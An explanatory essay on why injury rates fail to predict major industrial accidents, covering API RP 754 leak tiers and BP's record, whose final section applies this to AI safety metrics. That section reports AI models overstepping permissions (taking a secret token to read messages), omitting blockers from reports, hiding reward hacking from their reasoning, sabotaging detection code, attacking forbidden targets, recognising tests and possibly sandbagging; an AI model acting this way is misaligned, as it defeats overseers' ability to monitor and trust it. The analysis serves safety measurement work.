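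But a steady national ratio does not mean that preventing any injury also prevents its share of deaths. Bellamy and colleagues sorted the accidents into 36 types of hazard, such as falls from scaffolds, contact with moving machinery, and explosions. The average yearly decrease was 49 victims, and nine of these types accounted for 47 of them. Falls from ladders, falling objects and collisions with moving vehicles together caused more than a fifth of the accidents, and none of the three declined. The number of people trapped by machinery or moving objects rose.

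A made-up example shows why the type of hazard matters. Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year from slips, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, and 10 from toxic gas, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being fatal.

| | Injuries a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 110 | 1.10 |
| After halving slips | 60 | 1.05 |
| After halving gas injuries | 105 | 0.60 |

Each hazard has its own triangle, with a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths, so halving the injuries from one hazard halves its deaths. But the company's total injuries and deaths do not fall in proportion. Halving slip injuries cuts total injuries by 45 percent and total deaths by 5 percent, while halving gas injuries cuts total injuries by 5 percent and total deaths by 45 percent.

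Bellamy made a similar argument from accident data in 2015. *Seveso Accident Analysis and Safety Management System* (Vallerotonda, Pirone and colleagues, 2016) reports her finding that studying occupational accidents can help prevent major ones, provided both involve the same type of hazard. The 2016 paper adds that this contradicts the view that personal and process safety are totally unrelated. Her finding is also close to Heinrich's original proposal, since his ratio was for similar accidents.

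Vallerotonda and colleagues describe an Italian accident that shows how a minor mishap and a major accident can begin in the same way. A forklift driver at a chemical depot bumped a pallet, and a drum fell and spilled a reactive powder. The powder touched traces of acid, probably carried in on the forklift's wheels, and exploded. The building partly collapsed and killed the driver. Without the acid, the powder might only have needed sweeping up. An earlier dropped drum in the same warehouse would have been a useful warning, unlike an earlier fall down the stairs.

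Researchers at Britain's Health and Safety Executive found similar examples in the agency's own records. In one case described by Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, two workers fell ill after investigating a chlorine alarm without breathing equipment. Their employer reported two injuries. Inspectors found that pumps and seals had failed and chlorine had flowed backward through the water pipes, which none of the company's hazard studies had foreseen. The company argued that it would not have had to report the leak if nobody had been hurt. The agency disagreed, but it might never have learned of the leak without the injuries.

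At a whisky distillery, by contrast, about 2,000 liters of strong alcohol escaped through a broken sight glass. No one was hurt, so the leak could not have appeared in any injury record. In a third case, a worker fell from a roof at a chemical factory, and the report contained no direct lesson for process safety.

Injury reports are therefore worth searching for process hazards, and they are plentiful. Britain receives about 70,000 reports of non-fatal employee injuries a year across all industries, while the agency had only about 450 reports of dangerous leaks from the onshore process industries over seven years. But Clay and colleagues warn that injury reports give a distorted picture. They overrepresent accidents in which someone was nearby, such as a worker opening a pipe. They underrepresent unattended equipment and hidden design faults, such as an undersized relief valve, which injures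 no one until it is needed.

Even for a single type of hazard, fewer injuries need not mean fewer accidents. In the Dutch data, the number of people hurt by leaks from closed containers fell significantly. Bellamy and colleagues attribute much of this to fewer failures of personal protective equipment. If they are right, workers were better protected when something leaked, but the containers may have leaked as often as before.

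### Where the studies agree and conflict

None of this research supports treating a low overall injury rate as evidence that major hazards are under control. The American chemical data are the most relevant, and they show no connection between injury rates and major accidents. The British and Dutch work helps explain why, since most injuries come from hazards that cannot destroy a plant.

The evidence on high injury rates is less settled. Elliott and colleagues found only weak evidence that they indicate danger, and the construction and mining studies conflict on whether they accompany more deaths. Differences in the amount of data may partly explain the conflict, since a weak connection appears only in a large sample. The same hazards may also cause both minor injuries and deaths more often in mines than on building sites. Under either explanation, the mining result could be correct even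 if injury rates are a poor guide to explosions.

The data do not support the strongest claims on either side. Bellamy's finding is evidence against the view that personal and process safety have nothing in common. The study of chemical plants found no link, but it could have missed a modest one. There is also little evidence from refineries and drilling rigs, where BP's disasters happened. The chemical study included only 35 refineries and no drilling rigs, and it did not test whether injury rates in one period predicted accidents in the next.

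## Counting leaks and failed safeguards instead of injuries

Injury rates do not show whether major hazards are under control, so managers have to monitor the safeguards themselves or the leaks that follow when safeguards fail. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had warned BP about the limits of injury rates after Grangemouth, published a method for doing this in 2006. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association in the United States, published a standard in 2010.

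### A pair of indicators for each barrier

The British method comes from HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), often called HSG254. Managers list the ways a major accident could happen at their site. They then choose the few systems that matter most for preventing one, such as equipment maintenance or staff training, and write down what each should achieve. Each system gets one lagging indicator, which shows when it has failed, and one or two leading indicators, which show whether people are doing the work it depends on. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance".

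HSE works through the example of a chemical storage site with 160 tanks. Two of the site's systems end up with these indicators:

| | Inspection and maintenance | Staff competence |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Unexpected leaks caused by equipment failure | Product transfers that go wrong because staff lack knowledge or experience |
| Leading | Share of critical equipment that works properly when tested; share of repairs finished on time | Share of staff handling transfers who have the required competence |

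HSE considered using the share of inspections done on schedule, a common measure, but rejected it because test results better indicate whether the equipment will work. This addresses Hopkins's complaint that a plant can finish every inspection even when its equipment fails the tests.

Managers can also learn from comparing the two indicators. If the leading indicator looks good but leaks continue, the system probably does not work. If the leading indicator looks bad but there are no leaks, HSE suggests that the company is probably measuring something too far removed from the hazard. But where leaks are rare, a year without one may only be luck, and a manager who followed this advice too readily could discard a valid warning.

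Two other rules address failings that investigators found at BP. Senior managers, not the person responsible for the work, decide how far an indicator may worsen before it must be reported to them. When a company summarizes its sites with traffic-light colors, one red site can turn the company's overall indicator red. Before 2005, BP combined its refineries' figures in a way that could hide one bad site.

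A lagging indicator of this kind does not have to involve a leak. At Texas City, for example, a count of tower overfills would have included 15 of the 19 start-ups. But HSE's guidance is voluntary and each site picks its own indicators, so nobody can use them to compare companies.

### The American standard

In March 2007 the CSB recommended that API and the United Steelworkers union jointly develop a national standard for process safety indicators, some for public reporting and others for use inside each plant. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) gives two reasons. BP had collected some information that could have served as process safety indicators but had not used it systematically, and companies published little or nothing on their process safety performance.

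The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-supported engineering group, published a set of definitions in December 2007. According to CCPS, these became the basis of API's Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754), which came out in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The current third edition is *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021).

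RP 754 sorts indicators into four tiers. The thresholds below, from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), apply to most types of crude oil released outdoors within any one hour. The example events are illustrative.

| Tier | What it covers | Crude oil threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | 1,000 kg or 7 barrels | A pipe splits and spills 10 barrels |
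| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | 100 kg or 0.7 barrels | A valve leaks one barrel |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Set by each company | Operators fill a tower above its safe limit, but nothing escapes |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Set by each company | A relief valve inspection is a month overdue |

Only Tiers 1 and 2 count as process safety events for public reporting. More dangerous substances have lower thresholds. For the most toxic gases, a release of 5 kg is enough for Tier 1.

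A smaller release also belongs in Tier 1 if it kills a worker or causes a lost-time injury, puts a member of the public in hospital, leads officials to evacuate the neighborhood, or causes a fire or explosion with at least $100,000 in direct damage. It belongs in Tier 2 if it causes a recordable injury or $2,500 in fire damage. Falls and other accidents unconnected with a release do not count.

API calculates the Tier 1 rate like the injury rate, as events per 200,000 hours worked. It chose hours partly because companies already have them, but they are a poor measure of how much could leak. A refinery with 4 million hours and two Tier 1 events has a rate of 0.10. If it hires another 1,000 people and still has two events, the rate falls to 0.07, even though the condition of the pipes hasn't improved. API excludes hours spent on major construction projects, which would distort the rate in the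 same way.

### One leaking pump seal

Suppose the seal on an outdoor pump fails and crude oil runs onto the concrete at two gallons a minute. An operator notices after 20 minutes and shuts off the pump. Nothing catches fire and nobody is hurt, so the injury rate does not change. If the operator has avoided injury all year, the site may still be on track for a bonus.

The pump has lost 40 gallons, or 0.95 barrels, which is above the 0.7-barrel threshold and makes the leak a Tier 2 event. The company must record the cause, and API's reporting form has a specific entry for pump seals. If several of the year's events involve seals, managers have a reason to check the other pumps. Under HSE's method, the leak would count as a failure of inspection and maintenance whatever its size.

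The tier depends on where the leak happens and how fast it is. Indoors, where vapor collects and people have fewer ways out, the Tier 1 threshold is only 0.7 barrels, so the same leak would be a Tier 1 event. Outdoors, if the seal leaked at 0.4 gallons a minute for a day, the pump would lose almost 14 barrels. But it would lose only 0.57 barrels in any one hour, so the leak would not reach even Tier 2. A company would count this leak only if its own Tier 3 measures included slow leaks.

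The standard would have changed what Texas City counted. Staff there had recorded vapor releases from the blowdown drum as environmental matters or not at all. Under RP 754, a large enough release through a relief valve counts as a process safety event if it creates a flammable mixture at ground level, even if no one is there. The overfilled towers would still have gone uncounted unless the refinery had chosen to make them a Tier 3 measure. The same is true of the Deepwater Horizon's undetected kick in March 2010, because no fluid left the well.

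### BP's leak counts before and after the blowout

BP began publishing a company-wide count of losses of containment before RP 754 existed. The figures in this table come from BP's reviews for 2010 and for 2011 (BP, 2012).

| Year | Recordable injury rate | Losses of containment | Deaths of employees and contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.43 | 658 | 5 |
| 2009 | 0.34 | 537 | 18 |
| 2010 | 0.61 | 418 | 14 |
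| 2011 | 0.36 | 361 | 2 |

In 2009, the year before the blowout, BP's injury rate fell by 21 percent and its losses of containment fell by 18 percent. An executive who had learned from Texas City to distrust the injury rate would have been reassured by the drop in losses of containment. Most of the 18 deaths in 2009 were in a North Sea helicopter crash, which neither measure was designed to predict. Losses of containment fell by another 22 percent in 2010, even though that year included the largest offshore oil spill in American history, because the spill counted as a single loss. The injury rate nearly doubled that year, probably because BP hired so many people to clean up the oil.

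Figures for the whole Gulf of Mexico show the same problem. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, offshore operators reported eight losses of well control in 2008, six in 2009 and four in 2010, including Macondo. The government stopped deepwater drilling for part of 2010, which reduced the opportunities for further losses of control.

BP's recent reports use the API tiers. The event counts below and the latest oil spill count are from BP's *Sustainability Report 2025*. The earlier spill counts are from BP's *Safety* page.

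| Year | Tier 1 events | Tier 2 events | Total | Oil spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16 | 46 | 62 | — |
| 2022 | 17 | 33 | 50 | 108 |
| 2023 | 9 | 30 | 39 | 100 |
| 2024 | 3 | 35 | 38 | 96 |
| 2025 | 5 | 22 | 27 | 110 |

BP's total number of process safety events fell by 56 percent in four years, and BP says it has fallen in each of the past 12 years except 2019. The decline is too large and steady to be luck. BP sold its share of the Toledo refinery in 2023, so some of the decline may come from having a smaller business, but there is no obvious reason to doubt that its plants have fewer serious leaks than they used to. BP's recordable injury rate also fell by 21 percent in 2025.

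Oil spills, however, rose by 15 percent in 2025 while process safety events fell by 29 percent. The two counts follow different rules. Under RP 754, oil that is hard to ignite has a higher threshold, as much as seven barrels for Tier 2, and slow leaks may not qualify, so the additional spills may have been less dangerous. But they could also be early signs of worse maintenance, and someone who looked only at Tiers 1 and 2 would miss the increase.

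The figures also leave out several businesses that BP bought recently, including TravelCenters of America, a chain of truck stops with about 20,000 employees. Three of the four people who died working for BP in 2025 worked there. Truck stops have little to do with process safety, but leaving them out affects BP's injury figures.

### Rare events and incomparable ones

Tier 1 event counts are more relevant to explosions than injury counts, but they are much smaller, so chance affects them more. BP's Tier 1 events fell from nine in 2023 to three in 2024. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in seven. The fall from 16 in 2021 to five in 2025 is better evidence of a real decline, because a gap at least that wide would appear by chance only about one time in 40.

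Most individual sites have no Tier 1 events in a given year, since BP as a whole had only five. A refinery manager can therefore learn little about the risk of a major accident from the site's Tier 1 count, which is the problem the measure was supposed to solve. Harbour Energy, an oil and gas producer, reported no Tier 1 or Tier 2 events and no lost-time injuries in 2023, both for the first time. By the rule of three, one year without a process safety event is consistent with a true average of up to three a year. Near misses, unlike a count of zero, give managers something to investigate. In 2022 Harbour had recorded 13 incidents that could have seriously injured someone, up from eight the year before, which prompted its managers to act.

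The CSB raised this objection in 2012, calling RP 754 a positive step but saying that it concentrated on infrequent, lagging events and was not meant for offshore use. Keim, testifying for API, replied that whether an indicator was called leading or lagging mattered little as long as companies used it to prevent harmful leaks. This is a fair answer to the complaint about lagging measures, and close to Hopkins's view, but it doesn't address the complaint that the events are infrequent.

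The offshore gap has since narrowed. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers has adapted the API tiers for exploration and production, according to SPE's *Revised Report From IOGP Focuses on Process-Safety KPIs*, and API's standard now has an annex on drilling.

Tiers 3 and 4 are supposed to provide more frequent warnings. They can include failed alarm tests, operation outside safe limits and overdue repairs, which a single site may record every week. But each company defines these indicators for itself, as slides by Keim explain. One refinery may count every high-level alarm and another only those that trigger a shutdown, so a site with 200 Tier 3 events may be safer than a site with 20. This flexibility makes sense because a drilling rig and a refinery depend on different barriers, but it means that the public, and often a company's own head office, can compare sites only on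 the rarer events in Tiers 1 and 2.

API draws the tiers as a pyramid, with a few severe leaks at the top and many small failures at the bottom. The pyramid is better founded than Heinrich's triangle because everything in it concerns the control of hazardous material, but it can lead people to the same mistaken assumption that fewer small failures always mean a lower risk of severe ones. Replacing every worn pump seal would sharply reduce Tier 2 events at many plants, but it would not stop operators from overfilling a tower.

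BP's figures are not enough to show whether Tier 2 events predict Tier 1 events. Both have fallen since 2021, but they could have fallen for unrelated reasons, and from 2023 to 2024 they moved in opposite directions. A proper test would compare Tier 2 counts with later Tier 1 counts at many sites over many years.

### Bonuses for fewer leaks

BP now bases part of its executives' pay on these counts. Its annual report for 2025 describes a bonus formula that gave Tier 1 and Tier 2 events a weight of 7.5 percent each, cost reductions 25 percent and cash flow 30 percent. The formula contained no injury rate. It is tied much more closely to process safety than the Texas City bonus plan was before the explosion, but it still gives more weight to cutting costs than to preventing Tier 1 and Tier 2 events.

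The Tier 1 part of the bonus paid nothing for nine or more events, the target amount for six, and double that for four or fewer. BP had five. With so few events, the payout depends heavily on luck. If BP's true average stayed at six a year, executives would receive the maximum for Tier 1 in 29 percent of years and nothing in 15 percent.

BP also reduces the bonus when someone dies at work. After a contractor died in a fall from a ladder at a shop, BP cut the overall score from 1.63 to 1.59, out of a possible 2. The three deaths at the truck stops reduced bonuses only in that business, because BP excludes new acquisitions from the group's formula for up to three years.

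A leak is harder to hide than a sprained wrist, but classifying it takes judgment. Staff usually have to estimate how much escaped from the rate and duration of the leak. If they estimate 6.5 barrels instead of 7.5, the leak counts as a Tier 2 event instead of a Tier 1 event, and few people could prove them wrong. The direct cost of a fire is also open to dispute.

BP recorded six fewer Tier 1 events in 2024 and five more Tier 2 events, so the total fell only from 39 to 38. Reclassifying events from Tier 1 to Tier 2 would produce the same pattern, but nothing indicates that BP misclassified any, and chance could easily explain the change. The total is a useful check on any claim that severe events have become rarer, because moving events between tiers doesn't change it.

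Changes to the reporting rules can also lower the count without anyone cheating. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reported that the second edition of RP 754, published in 2016, raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000. A fire that caused $50,000 in damage and hurt nobody would have been a Tier 1 event under the first edition but a Tier 2 event under the second, so comparing Tier 1 counts from before and after the change exaggerates any improvement.

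### The 2022 fire near Toledo

On September 20, 2022, naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to gasoline, escaped and caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Two BP employees died. BP operated the refinery, one of the five that the Baker Panel had examined after Texas City.

BP had been counting process safety events for more than a decade by then. Its total fell from 62 to 50 in the year of the fire, although Tier 1 events rose from 16 to 17. Under the standard, a fatal fire counts as one Tier 1 event, the same as a harmless seven-barrel spill. BP's total therefore improved by 19 percent despite the fire, much as Transocean's bonus formula produced a good score for 2010.

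API has tried to deal with this by giving each Tier 1 event a severity weight, which the 2021 edition made compulsory. Tier 1 events vary widely in severity. The release at Texas City was about 51,900 gallons, or 177 times the Tier 1 threshold for a liquid of that kind. But like a weighted injury count, a weighted leak count reflects a disaster only after it has happened.

The fire shows that an accident can happen even when the number of leaks is falling and leaks are the right kind of hazard to count. Counting leaks may still be useful. BP might have had more fires if it had not worked to reduce leaks, and a single accident cannot settle whether it would have.

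The CSB's report on the Toledo fire also drew a connection to Texas City, describing the 2005 explosion as one of a few accidents that everyone in the chemical industry should know about. It urged companies to learn from past accidents so that failures such as the overflow of process vessels, which happened at Texas City, do not recur. To get warning of an overflow, a company has to count high liquid levels, which belong in Tier 3, where each company chooses what to count.

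### What had changed by 2025

The CSB reviewed the industry's progress in March 2025 in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. It had made 26 recommendations after Texas City and had closed 25 of them as successful, including the one concerning RP 754. The board had accepted RP 754 only in 2022, as an "acceptable alternative", because the drafting committee included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. The committee's three union members had also withdrawn in August 2009, before the first edition came out.

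API now also bars lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, and its guidance requires safer alternatives to open stacks where a release could form an explosive cloud. API published limits on working hours because some people in key jobs at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row.

Keeping trailers at a distance and strengthening buildings protect people even when every indicator is wrong. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s and later required blast-resistant ones during major maintenance. An operator who was inside a thick-walled control room when the refinery exploded in 2018 told investigators that the money spent on such protection had been worth it.

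The review lists what companies and standard-setters did but does not estimate how many accidents those actions prevented. In the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases New Report* (2025), chairperson Steve Owens said that "more still needs to be done to protect workers and communities".

The one recommendation still open asks OSHA to require companies to review the safety effects of reorganizations, staff reductions and budget cuts before making them, as they already must for changes to equipment. The CSB rates OSHA's response as unacceptable. At Texas City, years of spending cuts came before the rise in leaks, so a review of the cuts could have given a warning before leaks increased.

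## What the case means for how AI developers measure safety

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also publish safety figures. Many of these figures count frequent, visible, minor failures, such as false answers, refusals of harmless requests and small breaches of a task's rules. The failures that worry safety researchers most are rare or have not yet happened. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor) might disable the systems that supervise it and cause large-scale harm. If BP's experience applies to AI, fewer false answers and minor rule breaches do not show that such a disaster is becoming less likely.

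Critics of AI companies have made much the same point without mentioning BP. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong of an OpenAI safety report, objects to using tests of "mundane use" to draw broad conclusions about alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. The reviewer had earlier made the same complaint about Anthropic. The lesson of Texas City applies to AI by analogy, so it holds only where AI models resemble refineries in relevant ways.

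### What developers and testers publish

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on questions they could not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of such questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4 percent, according to the firm's post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and another from the previous month.

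The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios where they can break the rules to finish a task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of any model on the tracker, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at avoiding cheating but bad at avoiding guessing. Results from one model are weak evidence, but if they can differ this much between two kinds of minor failure, it is not obvious that either result predicts severe failures.

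Developers also publish their own tests, usually in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one of the most informative of these tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and replayed the last step of each with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. An automated monitor then graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 is behavior that is part of a broader harmful plan.

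| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

Counting serious flags separately is a better measure of safety than an injury rate, because a single total can hide a rise in serious cases. Total flags fell by 30 percent, from about 10,600 for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 7,400 for GPT-6 Astra. Serious flags halved, but if they had doubled, the total would still have fallen by 29 percent.

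The fall from 73 serious flags to 34 is also too large to be luck. But one category of misbehavior, searching for passwords and other credentials, became more common. In one serious case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking permission, the model took a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages.

The zeros at severity 4 relate most closely to the most important danger, but they are weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, zero cases in 54,218 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, which would produce about 550 cases over 10 million similar tasks. The calculation assumes that the monitor would recognize a severity 4 plan and that the replayed tasks resemble real ones.

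In November 2026 OpenAI released two newer models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce it.

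An agent's failure to mention a missing file is usually trivial, but people supervise agents partly by reading their reports. At Longford, nobody investigated the ice on the pipes because nobody had reported it. A developer might therefore worry about a rise in omissions more than their usual severity would justify.

Most of the newer models' other scores were similar to GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, interprets this as falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems harder as models improve. He could be right, but a critic who treats similar scores as a bad sign needs to say which scores would show progress.

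### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Google has published the closest AI parallel to a falling injury rate. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. One common form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score during training by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that detects when it is being tested and prints the expected answer.

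*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google sells.

| Measure | Change during training |
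|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period early in the run, and actual shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them, unmentioned shortcuts would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459. Mentioned ones would fall by only 10 percent, from 888 to about 801. The wording about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell much further, perhaps because the model wrote less about each shortcut it mentioned.

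Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since models can learn new shortcuts as training goes on whether or not anyone penalizes their reasoning. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

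At Texas City, workers who felt blamed for their injuries had a reason not to report them. Both there and in this training run, punishing reports of a problem made the reports less useful. This can happen without a model intending to conceal anything, because training makes whatever is penalized less common, and in this run that included the words that reported the problem.

The same effect could distort OpenAI's figures. Its monitor graded the 54,218 tasks by judging the models' reasoning, and the system card also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. The monitor found 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it was only 47 percent as likely to catch a serious case from GPT-6 Astra as one from GPT-5.6 Sol, the true number of serious cases would be the same for both models.

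There is no evidence that the monitor's performance fell that far. Several of OpenAI's other tests also measure a model's actions. In simulated workplaces, without the usual instructions about when to ask permission, misbehavior fell from 18.8 percent of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra. With those instructions, it fell from 8 percent to 3 percent. Less candid reasoning alone could not produce these declines, so at least part of the improvement in the tests is probably real.

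Training can also improve a score without improving much else. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to reduce misbehavior in older versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model instead to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training differed greatly from the test.

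A model's safety score can improve because the model behaves better in general or because it has learned the answers to that test. Kutasov and colleagues could tell which had happened only because they had kept a second set of tests separate from the training. Managers at Texas City could not tell from the injury rate alone whether their refinery was better run or had only become better at preventing minor accidents such as falls.

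### Reasons to doubt the analogy

A refinery can fix its ladders and neglect its pipes because they are separate objects. But an AI model's false answers and its worst actions come from the same neural network. In the simple model of injury and disaster rates, this would mean a larger shared factor, c, so minor failures would predict severe ones better than they do at a refinery.

Experiments support this objection. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no hostile answers to these questions.

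Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began doing worse things that nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

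Because of these results, a developer should treat a rise in petty cheating as a serious warning. The evidence for it is stronger than for a high injury rate at a refinery, because the researchers deliberately caused the minor failure and then observed the severe ones.

But the same experiments give less support to the idea that a low rate of minor failures is reassuring. After the model learned to cheat, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave it standard safety training on chat conversations. It then behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. The failures had a common cause, and the training removed only the ones a chat test could detect.

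They also weakened the link between cheating and worse behavior by changing the training instructions. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model cheated just as much, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. Betley and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on insecure code stayed well behaved if users in the training examples asked for the code for a security class. The same number of minor failures can therefore accompany very different levels of severe misbehavior, depending on what else the training taught the model.

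A second objection is that AI developers can test for disasters directly, by running a model millions of times in a simulation without harming anyone. A refinery manager cannot run a plant tens of thousands of times to see how often it explodes, and the tower at Texas City had only 19 recorded start-ups in five years.

Developers can estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this by measuring the probability of a harmful response to each test question instead of waiting for one to occur. Most questions are very unlikely to produce a harmful response, but a few are much more likely to. As the number of questions grows, the highest probability found tends to rise predictably, so the researchers could extend the trend to larger numbers of questions. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000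 times as many questions as they had started with.

For example, a model might give no harmful responses in 10,000 tests. From that count alone, the developer could conclude only that the rate of harmful responses is probably below about 3 in 10,000 (the rule of three, at 95% confidence). But suppose the worst question among the first 100 had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful response, the worst among 1,000 had a one-in-10-million chance, and the worst among 10,000 had a one-in-100,000 chance. That trend would suggest a serious problem by the time the model had answered a few million questions. No refinery has an equivalent method for estimating the chance of an explosion from its own operating record.

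OpenAI has also built tests for behavior much more serious than giving a false answer. It designed one after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved more severely than usual while working on difficult hacking exercises. In the new test, a model gets the hardest of these exercises, and testers add an easier target that the rules forbid it to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

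This kind of learning was missing at Texas City, where nobody investigated the earlier start-ups that had overfilled the tower. The test is also a much better measure of severe failure than a count of false answers. But OpenAI warns that the zero doesn't show that the model would respect every limit in real use, since the test covers only two planted targets in unusually hard exercises. On September 9, 2026, six days after releasing the model, OpenAI expanded its warnings about what zero failures can show. It had called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" at launch, according to Transformer, an online publication about AI.

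### Models that recognize a test

Running many tests helps only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Unlike pressure gauges and relief valves, AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Developers can see this when a model's written reasoning mentions the test.

In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work OpenAI took the tasks from. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave another model pairs of records, one real and one replayed, and asked it to pick the real one. That model wrongly chose the replay 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

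Awareness at that level would not distort the results much. Suppose a model seriously misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 9.6 percent of tests, the measured rate would be about 0.9 per 1,000, close to the true rate. If it recognizes 90 percent, the measured rate would be 0.1 per 1,000, and the developer would underestimate the risk by a factor of 10.

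The larger distortion is more likely in tests of severe failures, because dramatic situations look less like ordinary work. An agent that finds an unguarded target beside an impossible exercise may have more reason to suspect a test than one fixing a routine bug. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was especially common in its test with the forbidden target. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether GPT-6 Astra's good score there reflects such reasoning. The evidence does not settle this, and the post notes that OpenAI compared in only three tests how often the two models reasoned this way, and that the older model did so more often in two of them.

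Removing the cases in which a model mentions a test is also less useful if models increasingly recognize tests without saying so. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6 Astra could already do this, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor.

A model might also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI bases this assessment largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, so the assessment is evidence of what the model can do, not of what it does by default. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, has nevertheless said he is very worried that the model is underperforming on safety work.

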